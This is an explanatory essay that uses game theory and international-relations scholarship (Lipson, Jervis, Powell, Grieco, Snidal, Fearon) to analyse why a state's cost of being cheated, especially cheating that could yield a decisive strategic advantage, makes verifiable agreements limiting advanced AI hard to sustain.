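# Decisive Strategic Advantage and the Cost of Being Exploited in AI Agreements

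## What are relative gains, defection and decisive strategic advantage?

States often make agreements that leave each of them better off, but no world government enforces the terms. A state that signs has to consider what happens if it keeps its word and a partner does not. How much cheating it can tolerate depends on what the agreement covers. It can live with some cheating that brings a partner only a modest gain. But even one undetected violation might be too dangerous if it could give the partner a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

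*Defection* means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while the other side keeps it. A state defects if it joins the international phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and secretly keeps making them. It also defects if it promises not to train AI models above a certain size and then trains one in a guarded data centre. The CFC maker earns some money, and the ozone layer that everyone shares recovers a little more slowly. The AI violator's gain is far less certain. It might get a somewhat better model than its rivals have, but some analysts expect much more, up to a military lead that the rivals could never undo. The *cost of being exploited* is what a state that kept its promise loses when the other side defects.

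### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually start on such problems with the prisoner's dilemma, which most accounts trace to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the version below, each of two states either keeps an agreement or defects. The letters are standard notation, and the numbers are illustrative payoffs for State A.

| | State B keeps the agreement | State B defects |
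|---|---|---|
| State A keeps the agreement | R, the reward: 3 | S, the sucker's payoff: 0 |
| State A defects | T, the temptation: 5 | P, the punishment: 1 |

State B faces the same choice with the same payoffs. Any game with the ranking T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping it. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting too and 0 by keeping the agreement. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. Both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player only has to know its own payoffs for this argument to work. A state can therefore find defection the better move even if it doesn't suspect its partner of anything.

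The definition uses only the order of the payoffs, so the game is the same whether S is 0 or −20, but the difference matters a lot to a government deciding whether to sign.

Two players are also too few to model an agreement like the CFC phase-out. The public goods game, described in the same encyclopedia, fits better. Each player can put its endowment into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all players. Suppose 100 states hold one unit each and the pot triples. Each state ends up with 3 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If a single state holds back, it ends up with 3.97 and the other 99 get 2.97. It has exploited them, but each of them loses 0.03 and is still far better off than with no agreement.

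That lone cheat is a free rider. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a worse kind of defector, the foul dealer, whose defection leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his main example, disarmament, one armed holdout can subjugate everyone who gave up their weapons. A small producer of banned CFCs looks like a free rider. Whether a state that cheated on an AI agreement would be a foul dealer depends on how much the forbidden model could do for it.

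### The assurance game

Swapping two numbers in the table, so that R is 5 and T is 3, makes cheating on a cooperative partner worse than cooperating with it. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter should stay if he expects the other to stay, and otherwise go after a hare. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable in this game, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, whereas only mutual defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

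In an assurance game, neither side wants to exploit a partner that keeps the agreement, but fear can still wreck it. The lower S is, the less fear it takes. With the numbers above, State A does better by keeping the agreement if it thinks the chance that B will keep it is more than one-third. If S falls from 0 to −20, A needs to be more than 91 percent sure that B will keep the agreement, even though neither side has become greedier and B is no less trustworthy.

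If A has no idea what B will do, one rule is to treat both possibilities as equally likely. A should then defect whenever T + P is greater than R + S, which in this example means whenever S is below −1. A more pessimistic rule compares only the worst outcome of each choice. Under that rule A defects in every assurance game, because S is always the worst payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such pessimism makes sense against an opponent who gains only from A's losses. But a partner in a stag hunt may be happy to see A do well.

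So it matters which of the two games a limit on advanced AI would resemble. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain) is an assurance game, or "trust dilemma", because a state that raced would risk war with its rivals and might lose control of what it built. On their account, states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed that others would.

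The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason for caution about all such classifications. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he complains that the theory of cooperation offers no guidance on how states rank the possible outcomes, so most of the effort goes into arguing about which preferences are right. That warning seems fair for AI. Whether T lies above or below R depends on what the technology would do and on what governments think it would do, and neither can be determined from the table.

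### Repeated play

States usually deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. In Fearon's example, two rivals can leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that if it shot one down, it would lose its own. Cooperation holds if both care enough about future losses to forgo the immediate gain from defecting.

The discount factor, δ, measures how much it counts. This is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma numbers, and suppose that each state keeps the agreement until the other defects and then defects for ever. Keeping the agreement brings 3 now, 3δ for the next round, 3δ² for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

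δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which here is 2/4, or one half. A state that values the next round at half of this one, or more, has no reason to cheat. If T rises from 5 to 21, the threshold climbs to 0.9.

S does not appear in this formula because the formula describes the decision of a would-be cheat facing a partner whose response is certain. It assumes the victim can still retaliate after the first betrayal. If the betrayal cripples the victim, no punishment follows, and the would-be cheat loses that reason to cooperate.

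δ can represent either a state's patience or the probability of another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Political scientists use the term *shadow of the future* for how much expected later dealings affect a present choice. As δ approaches zero, that effect disappears and the states face the same choice as in a single round.

A known end date can have a similar effect. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Since defection is expected in the last round anyway, the threat of it can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't seem to reason quite this way, since they play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

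A long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can also delay its signing. States have to settle the terms first, and Fearon shows with a formal model that a long shadow can make them bargain harder, because terms that will last for decades are worth holding out for.

### Absolute and relative gains

All the payoffs up to this point count only what a state gets for itself. These are *absolute gains*. *Relative gains* are how much more or less a state gets than its rival. Suppose State A can choose between two agreements with State B:

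- Under the first, A gains 10 and B gains 14. A's absolute gain is 10 and its relative gain is −4.
- Under the second, A gains 6 and B gains 3. A's absolute gain is 6 and its relative gain is +3.

If A cares only about its own prosperity, it takes the first. If A worries about what B might do with the extra 4, it may give up some wealth and take the second, which B may well refuse for the same reason. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) describes this as the issue that divides two schools of thought. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states focus mainly on absolute gains, and they emphasise the prospects for cooperation. Structural realists assume that states care largely about relative gains, and they emphasise the prospects for conflict. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) notes that relative gains are harder to assess than absolute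 gains, which an observer could in theory measure objectively.

Concern for relative gains can change which game two states are playing. In the earlier assurance game, R is 5, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Suppose each state now adds its lead over its rival to its own payoff, or subtracts its deficit. When both cooperate or both defect, neither leads, so R and P stay the same. A lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0, so T rises to 6 and S falls to −3. The ranking is now T > R > P > S, which is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the agreement and its material results have not changed.

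### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme relative gain is one that ends the rivalry. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) and defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". He asked whether one project to build machine intelligence might get that far ahead of the rest and, separately, whether the winner would use its advantage to suppress competitors.

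Later writers have adapted the idea to states in different ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman write of a "decisive military advantage" over states without superintelligence. They think it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, because a rival that can still destroy cities remains a serious threat.

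On any of these definitions, a DSA is relative to the competition at the time. The topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could plausibly give a DSA over competitors who have only current systems, yet give none over competitors who are slightly behind. A claim that some future system would be decisive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what systems competitors would have.

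If cheating on an agreement could lead to a DSA, almost every feature of the game discourages cooperation. The payoff for cheating (T) rises because the cheater wins the whole contest. The payoff for being cheated (S) falls because the victim might lose its independence. The shadow of the future also shortens, because a defeated rival cannot retaliate in a later round.

### What an AI agreement might restrict

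What counts as defection depends on what an agreement forbids, and the proposals for AI vary. One approach sets a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes as the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must check all computing capacity beyond it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit by what a model can do, but they use computation as the available proxy. Their draft also restricts research into better training methods, and *Verifying Restrictions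 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses how to check compliance with such rules. A second approach forbids superintelligence itself. Katzke and Futerman want states to verify that none of them is pursuing a project to build it. Others would replace separate national programmes with a shared one, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work). Under a ban on separate programmes, a state could defect by running its own, whatever the size of the models it trained.

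## Why does being cheated cost more in security agreements than in economic ones?

Governments have agreed on far more lasting rules about trade and money than about weapons. In both fields, no authority stands above the states. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, and it is a common explanation for the trouble with arms agreements. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, asks why the two fields differ so much despite sharing this condition. He accepts that without anarchy, states wouldn't fear each other's arms as they do, but he thinks it misleading to stress anarchy alone when so much economic cooperation exists alongside it.

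Lipson traces the difference to the immediate and possibly grave loss a state takes when it cooperates alone on security, and to the greater danger it runs if it can't properly monitor what its partner is doing. The structure of the game doesn't explain the difference, because two governments that promise to cut tariffs can face the same prisoner's dilemma as two that promise to cut missiles, and both pairs will have to deal with each other again.

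Suppose a country breaks a trade agreement by secretly subsidising its steelmakers. Steelmakers abroad lose orders and complain, and a year or two later their government discovers the subsidy and puts a tariff on the imported steel. Despite its losses, the injured country can still retaliate as strongly as it could on the first day. Now suppose that two rivals agree to scrap their missiles and one of them hides a few hundred. The other may have no means of retaliating by the time it finds out.

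Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, attacks the school of thought to which Lipson's article belongs but accepts this part of the article. He quotes Lipson on the "special peril of defection" in military affairs and explains that weapons can shift the balance of power quickly, which may give a cheating state the chance to inflict a decisive defeat. This undermines tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. A state that plays tit-for-tat accepts that it may lose one round before it can respond. That loss is tolerable in trade, but in a military contest the state might not survive to respond.

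Monitoring matters more in security agreements for the same reason, since a warning helps the victim only if it arrives before the damage does. Lipson's example is SALT II, the 1979 treaty that would have limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Its opponents in the United States stressed how hard it would be to check Soviet compliance. Lipson attributes this difficulty to the characteristics of particular weapons, the treaty's provisions and the limits of remote surveillance, which the two sides relied on because they had no on-site inspections.

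Economic cheating can be hard to see too. Countries can keep out imports with nontariff barriers such as quotas and technical standards, and Lipson says a major achievement of the Tokyo Round of trade talks was making these barriers more visible to foreign producers. Those producers lose sales for as long as a hidden barrier lasts, but their government can usually still respond.

Lipson allows for exceptions, mainly in monetary affairs. He thinks the most notable came on August 15, 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Governments that had trusted the American promise and kept their dollars could no longer redeem them. This was about as sudden as an economic defection can be, but no country lost its independence because of it.

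### What a state can do if it can afford to be cheated

Much of this rests on Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which starts from the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and examines what makes cooperation more likely despite this. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more likely when R (the reward for mutual cooperation) or S (the payoff to a state that cooperates alone) is higher, when T (the temptation to defect) or P (the payoff when both defect) is lower, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Of these, Jervis thinks the fear of a low S drives the security dilemma most strongly.

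Jervis illustrates this with the stag hunt. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go after a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can wait for the stag. States are usually more like the well-fed hunter because they are much harder to destroy than people are, and Jervis sees this as one of the main reasons international life isn't worse.

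A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what the other side does before deciding. In the standard game, both sides choose at once, so a nervous state has to defect in case the other does. A state that can wait doesn't have to match every new weapon in peacetime or react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Because it stays calm, its neighbours have less to fear.

American officials disagreed about how bad it would be to come second in the race for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Anyone who believed this had little reason to wait and see what Moscow did.

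Jervis finds the same contrast between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait for a troublemaker on the Continent to reveal his intentions before acting. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolutions abroad would spread. If it waited for proof, it might be too late to act. Austria could protect itself only by threatening its neighbours, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of other states. British leaders rejected that claim.

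Losing little when exploited isn't enough to make a state cooperate. A state that is safe from cheating because it is much stronger than everyone else can use that safety to exploit them. If it would also do perfectly well without any agreement, its partners have little leverage over it. In Jervis's best case, therefore, a state loses little if a partner cheats but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses.

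Lipson quotes this passage in a note and adds that he thinks such situations are more common in economic issues, though he doesn't count cases. His view is understandable, since one country's hidden subsidy does modest harm to its trading partners, while a general return to high tariffs would hurt all of them for years.

Some military arrangements also fit the description. Jervis says that states come close to it when defence is easier than attack, or when each side can destroy the other and neither can protect itself. If two nuclear powers are in the second situation, one gains little by hiding a few extra missiles, because the other can still retaliate. An agreement on AI could therefore resemble a trade deal, in that a violation would change little, even if both governments classed it as a national security matter.

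States can also deliberately change how much harm being exploited would do. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union built better-protected missiles, because a Soviet government that felt less exposed to a surprise attack would have less reason to strike first. The United States would give up some of its power to coerce, but it would face a less nervous opponent.

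The same approach also works outside the arms race. When white residents of Rhodesia were deciding whether to leave the country, one proposal would have guaranteed them fair payment for their property if they left. Jervis assumes that they were willing to stay if most others did, but that in a mass exodus the last to leave would get the least for their houses and have the most trouble finding a country to take them. The guarantee would have made them more likely to stay, because they would lose less money on their property if they waited and had to leave later.

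The worst outcome is the loss of sovereignty, but Jervis expects a state to fear this less if the two countries share a culture or have compatible ideologies, or if its own citizens expect to become richer. By the same reasoning, a state would be less alarmed if a close ally gained a decisive strategic advantage than if an ideological enemy did.

### Why retaliation works better in trade

Lipson and Jervis look mainly at the victim. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane consider what the would-be cheat faces after cheating. They name four things that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do and quick feedback when others change their behaviour.

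Long horizons matter because a state that expects to deal with a partner for twenty years has twenty years of benefits to lose by cheating. Stakes are regular if each round is worth about as much as the last. When they aren't, a state can keep a hundred small promises and break the one that matters, so its partners can learn little from its good record about what it will do when the stakes are high. Information has to be reliable because a state that can't tell cheating from an honest mistake will sometimes punish an innocent partner and sometimes fail to punish a guilty one.

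Slow feedback makes cheating more tempting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, a discount factor δ of one half was enough to deter it, but only because the victim noticed after a single round. If the cheat goes unnoticed for n rounds, it collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δⁿ ≥ 1/2.

For n = 2, δ has to be at least 0.71, and for n = 5, at least 0.87. A treaty that would hold between fairly impatient states with good inspectors may hold only between very patient states if violations take five years to detect.

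Axelrod and Keohane find that the shadow of the future separates military from economic issues more sharply than the payoffs do. In economic dealings, neither side can usually eliminate the other or change the game fundamentally in one move, so a government considering cheating has to take retaliation into account. A successful surprise attack can destroy the victim's ability to respond, which some German leaders hoped for in 1914.

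An extension of the same example gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose there is a chance k that the first betrayal cripples the victim for good, after which the cheat gets 5 in every round instead of 1. Cooperation then holds only if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − k)).

When k = 0, this is the old threshold of one half. It rises to two thirds when k is one quarter and to 1 when k is one half, at which point no state that discounts the future at all will keep the agreement. With these payoffs, an even chance that the victim falls is enough to make the threat of punishment useless, however long the two states expect to go on dealing with each other.

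Axelrod and Keohane, however, don't think military issues are always more conflictual than economic ones. For example, Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other added to its arms. Two countries in a trade war may have much less in common.

### How sure does a state have to be?

A state that signs an agreement never knows for certain that its partner will comply. The assurance game, in which neither side wants to cheat if the other complies, shows how much doubt a state can have about its partner and still be better off complying. As illustrative payoffs, let R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = −L, where L is what a state loses if it keeps the agreement and its partner doesn't.

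Call the chance of being cheated q. If the state cooperates, it gets 3 with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. If it defects, it gets 2 when its partner complies and 1 when its partner defects too. Cooperating is at least as good when

3(1 − q) − Lq ≥ 2(1 − q) + q,

which simplifies to

q ≤ 1/(2 + L).

With L = 0, the state can accept a 50 percent chance that its partner will cheat. With L = 8 it can accept only 10 percent, and with L = 98 only 1 percent. In that last case, a government could be 98 percent confident that a rival will keep its word and still do better by breaking the agreement first.

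More attractive terms are of limited help. Getting back from 1 percent to 10 percent when L is 98 requires raising R from 3 to 13, which increases the advantage of mutual cooperation over cheating on a loyal partner from 1 to 11. A treaty can seldom provide that much extra benefit.

Inspections can do more. Suppose inspectors catch nine in ten violations early enough for the victim to stop complying and protect itself. In those cases, the victim gets the payoff for mutual defection, 1, instead of −L. The largest acceptable chance of cheating then changes as follows.

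| Loss if cheated (L) | Without inspection | If inspectors catch 90 percent in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 8 | 10% | 53% |
| 98 | 1% | 9% |

These figures understate the value of inspection because they leave out any cheats whom the inspectors would deter. But in the last row, where the loss is 98, a state still could not accept a one-in-ten risk even if the system caught nine violations in ten, which would be a good rate by the standards of arms control. Lipson's two differences multiply each other here because each missed violation matters more when the loss is larger.

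The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Lipson quotes, argued that a state dealing with a potential enemy should want evidence that its confidence is justified, not just the feeling of confidence. Good inspections can supply some of that evidence. But as Jervis points out, even a perfect inspection system can't guarantee that the other side won't develop aggressive intentions later, because leaders can't bind their successors or even themselves.

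Another remedy is to split one large transaction into many small ones. Two states that want to scrap a thousand missiles each can do it a hundred at a time and check after every step. If one cheats, the other has lost a hundred missiles' worth of security and can stop. Jervis thinks wars between basically satisfied states would be much more common if international politics weren't usually a series of small transactions like this. But the method works only if a small violation brings only a small gain. It would give no protection if the first undetected violation were decisive.

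Fear of the worst outcome can also lead people to overlook the best one. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

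The prospect of a large loss can make an agreement harder to reach just when it would be most useful. The more harm two states could do to each other, the more they would gain from restraint, but the less doubt they can tolerate about each other. Lipson saw this happening in the early 1980s, as the superpowers grew more afraid of a pre-emptive strike and found it harder to cooperate on strategic weapons.

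### Falling behind without being cheated

These calculations all concern a partner that breaks the agreement. A state may also reject an agreement that it expects everyone to keep, because a rival would gain more from it. Mearsheimer lists concern about cheating and concern about relative gains as separate obstacles to cooperation, though people often conflate them. He criticises liberal institutionalists for dealing only with cheating.

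The political scientist Joseph Grieco had made the case for the second in 1988. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco argues that a state will refuse to join an arrangement, or will leave one, if it believes that its partners are gaining more. Such a state objects to the terms, and it can do so even if nobody has lied or hidden anything.

Inspectors can reassure a government that thinks its partner will cheat, but not one that expects to fall behind even if both sides comply. They may even confirm that government's worries by documenting how well the other side is doing. Such a government needs better terms, such as a larger share of the benefits or compensation from somewhere else.

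Mearsheimer cites several studies in which fear about relative gains mattered more than fear of cheating. Stephen Krasner found that, in global communications, states were remarkably unconcerned about cheating but deeply worried about relative gains. Grieco studied American and European efforts to reduce non-tariff trade barriers and found that their success depended mainly on how the gains were distributed. Michael Mastanduno found the same concern behind American policy towards Japan on the FSX fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

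These cases show that a government can have one of the two fears without the other, but they don't show that the governments feared for their survival. The United States and its trading partners were mostly allies. Powell and Mearsheimer both doubt that fear for survival explains the trade disputes Grieco studied. In Powell's model, concern for relative gains depends on whether a rival could use its gains in war. Some of the concern in these disputes may have been commercial, since a government that wants its own firms to lead an industry has reason to care how foreign firms do.

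Mearsheimer still thinks that relative gains undermine the division between economic and security affairs. Lipson's contrast holds for cheating, because a broken trade agreement seldom leads to a swift military defeat. But military power depends heavily on economic power, so a trade agreement could slowly make a rival more dangerous even if nobody cheats.

The same could happen with AI. Two states might both respect a limit on the size of training runs, with inspectors confirming it every month, and one might still pull ahead because its firms and armed forces made better use of the models the limit allowed.

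## When does a rival's gain become a threat?

A state can gain from an agreement that everyone keeps and still fall behind its rival. Whether it should worry depends on what the rival could do with the lead. Grieco treated a dislike of falling behind as part of what states want. Powell derived it from the danger of war, so he expected its strength to vary with circumstances.

### Grieco's utility function

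In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco argues that neoliberal institutionalists misunderstand how anarchy makes states reluctant to cooperate. He describes states as "defensive positionalists", whose basic aim in any relationship is to keep others from improving their relative capabilities. He puts this into a utility function, a formula for how much an outcome is worth to a state:

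U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U falls when the partner gains more than the state and rises when the state gains more. Grieco holds that k is above zero even between allies.

In the earlier example, a state chooses between an agreement that brings it 10 and its rival 14 and one that brings it 6 and its rival 3. The first is worth 10 − 4k to the state and the second 6 + 3k. If k is zero, the state picks the first. If k exceeds 4/7, it picks the second, and if k exceeds 2.5, it would rather have no agreement than sign the first.

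Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that this formula allows deals that Grieco's verbal argument rules out. Grieco writes that a state will turn down an arrangement if its partners gain more. But suppose a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7. Then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should sign even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

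Lieshout also complains that Grieco ignores what happens without an agreement. A state about to be destroyed by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. A government that expected an unrestrained AI race to end in disaster might likewise accept a limit that favoured its rival.

The larger gap in Grieco's account is that the formula gives no way to work out whether k should be 0.1 or 10 for a particular pair of states, and nearly everything depends on k's size.

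### Powell's reply

Powell uses a simple game-theoretic model to trace states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. In the model, a state cares about its own gains. But where force is effective and does little harm to the state using it, a rival can use a relative gain now to take something later, leaving the first state with an absolute loss. Where fighting would do the rival more harm than good, it can do less with its lead and cooperation is easier. Many of the differences between realists and neoliberals are then special cases of a single model.

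A two-period example illustrates the reasoning, though it is not Powell's own model. States A and B each own 100. In the first period, they can sign an agreement that gives A another 10 and B another 30. In the second period, either can attack, and the winner takes everything both sides own. Two equally rich states have an even chance of winning, but a state that is 20 ahead has a two-thirds chance. War also costs each side a fixed amount, whoever wins.

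If they sign, A has 110 and B has 130, for a total of 240. B can therefore expect 160 from a war, minus what it would lose by fighting.

| | War costs each side 10 | War costs each side 40 |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks after signing: B's expected result | 150 | 120 |
| B keeps the peace after signing: B's result | 130 | 130 |
| A signs, and B does what is best for B: A's expected result | 70 | 110 |
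| A refuses to sign: A's result | 100 | 100 |

A should refuse the agreement if war costs 10, because B will attack, but sign it if war costs 40, because B will keep the peace. In both cases, B gains three times as much as A from the agreement, and A cares only about what it ends up with.

B could promise not to attack, but nobody could enforce the promise. A couldn't easily secure peace through concessions either, because B would want at least 20 to give up the war, which would leave A with 90 and make B even stronger. With a more even split, in which each side gained 20, neither would have an edge and both would sign, even if losses from war were 10. Low losses from war narrow the range of acceptable terms but don't rule out agreement, as long as the two sides can divide the gains, which is easier with money than with military know-how.

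Grieco's formula alone could still describe A's behaviour. Under the formula, signing is worth 10 − 20k to A. In the first column, signing leaves A 30 worse off than refusing, so A acts as if k were 2. In the second column, signing leaves A 10 better off, so A acts as if k were zero. Here k depends on the cost of war, whereas Grieco treats it as part of the state's preferences.

Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, makes a similar criticism. He allows that Grieco's function might be a "reduced form", meaning a formula that sums up the results of some underlying process without describing it. But Grieco apparently claims that every state's utility must include a term for relative gains, and Powell answers that this may be true of a particular model but not of all models.

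The concern for relative gains then becomes an outcome to explain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay by a political scientist, compares this to how economists study firms. A monopolist behaves differently from a firm with many competitors, but economists assume that both want to maximise profit. If realists and neoliberals simply assume different preferences, they can't settle their dispute with evidence. Powell's version is easier to test because it implies that the same state should worry more about relative gains when attack gets easier.

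The prisoner's dilemma may have helped to hide this. Powell notes that in a single round, defecting is best whatever the other side does, so knowing what a state wants is enough to predict what it will do. It stops being enough only when the state's best move depends on what it expects others to do.

The essay goes further and argues that all gains are relative when states bargain over something they have to divide. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had, and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The argument works well for a border but less well for an agreement that removes a danger to both sides, such as a limit on AI systems that neither knows how to control. Both sides could be safer than before, though they might still quarrel over who gives up more.

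Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these points in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One plausible source is bargaining power, since a stronger state can often insist on better terms without going to war. But a state that cares about the gap for this reason is still concerned with its own later gains, so this source fits Powell's approach fairly well.

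More recent theory still links trade to possible war. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that divide their income between consumption, investment and arms. Trade today affects the balance of power tomorrow, so one country can find trade unappealing if there is some chance of a later conflict.

A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme version of the first column in the table, since its holder could win a war with little loss or get its way by threats. Two states with a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, are at the other extreme. War between them could destroy more than either could gain, so each can tolerate a good deal of growth in the other. On Powell's reasoning, a rival's AI lead should alarm a nuclear power to the extent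 that it could let the rival use force against that power with little loss.

### Does the number of states matter?

Duncan Snidal makes a different argument against the realists in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He grants that states may seek relative gains, and finds that this hinders cooperation between two states. But it matters much less if the states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

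The earlier assurance game became a prisoner's dilemma when each state gave full weight to the gap between its payoff and its rival's (k = 1). For any k, a state with a cooperative partner gets 3 + 3k from cheating and 5 from cooperating, so it prefers to cheat only if k is above two-thirds.

The effect of numbers is easiest to see with a third state. Suppose that A compares its own gain with the average gain of its rivals, that k is 3, and that A can sign the agreement that brings it 10 and B 14. (These numbers are again illustrative and don't come from Snidal.)

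- If A and B are the only states, the agreement is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2 to A, which refuses.
- If there is also a State C, which gains nothing, the average gain of A's rivals is 7. The agreement is now worth 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 to A, which signs.
- If A refuses and C takes its place, B gains 14, C gains 10 and A gains nothing. A's result is −3 × 12 = −36.

A state surrounded by possible partners can fall behind by staying out of agreements. But the example depends on averaging the other states' gains. If B is the only state that could ever attack A, the fact that C gained nothing gives A no reason to feel safer. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with a further proof that his main result doesn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

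Snidal's result probably doesn't offer much comfort about AI. If the United States and China were the only states able to build the most advanced systems, their contest would be close to the two-state case, where he agrees that relative gains impede cooperation. He also allows that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest.

Powell notes that in a world of only two states, neither can look for allies, so each has to build up its own strength. In reality, other countries could side with whichever power was falling behind, but allies don't always come together in time. Powell mentions several scholars who cite Rome's expansion as a case in which no balance formed against a rising power. Allies would also need something useful to contribute before the leader got too far ahead.

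A decisive lead would cause a further problem for the argument from numbers. In trade, one rival's gain may matter little to a state with many rivals, but a lead that lets its holder dominate everyone is dangerous whoever gets it. Suppose that each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of secretly reaching such a lead. With ten rivals, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 40 percent, so more competitors would make an agreement harder to trust.

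Lieshout argues that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for members to notice when one of them fails to do its part. Although two powers that agreed to limit AI would have the most reason to fear each other's gains, each would have only one rival to watch.

### Fearon's war constraint

Powell's reasoning starts from the chance that a rival will attack. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, also considers the cost of preventing an attack. In his model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can be used to take territory, but they also influence how the states settle other disputes. Both states would benefit from arming less, but if they cut arms past a limit that Fearon calls the "war constraint", one of them would do better to fight.

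States can cooperate much as neoliberals expect when the constraint is loose, but when it is tight they have to spend heavily on arms to keep the peace, and realists have good reason to be pessimistic.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend the model, and their simplest version makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Each state has resources of 1 per period and spends a on arms. In peacetime the states evenly divide some disputed issues worth γ. If they fight, the loser is gone for good. The winner takes all the issues, gains territory worth μ per period and can stop buying arms. War costs the winner c per period, and p is the attacker's chance of winning. With these payoffs, a state has no reason to attack if

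γ/2 + δ(1 − a) ≥ p[γ − c + δ(1 + μ)].

The left side is the value of peace and the right side is the value of war. Suppose γ is 0.4, μ is 0.5, c is 0.2 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the states spend a tenth of their resources on arms, neither attacks unless it has more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. If they spend four-tenths, that threshold falls to about 48 percent. Heavy arms spending makes peace less attractive because a state at peace has to keep spending on arms, while a victor doesn't.

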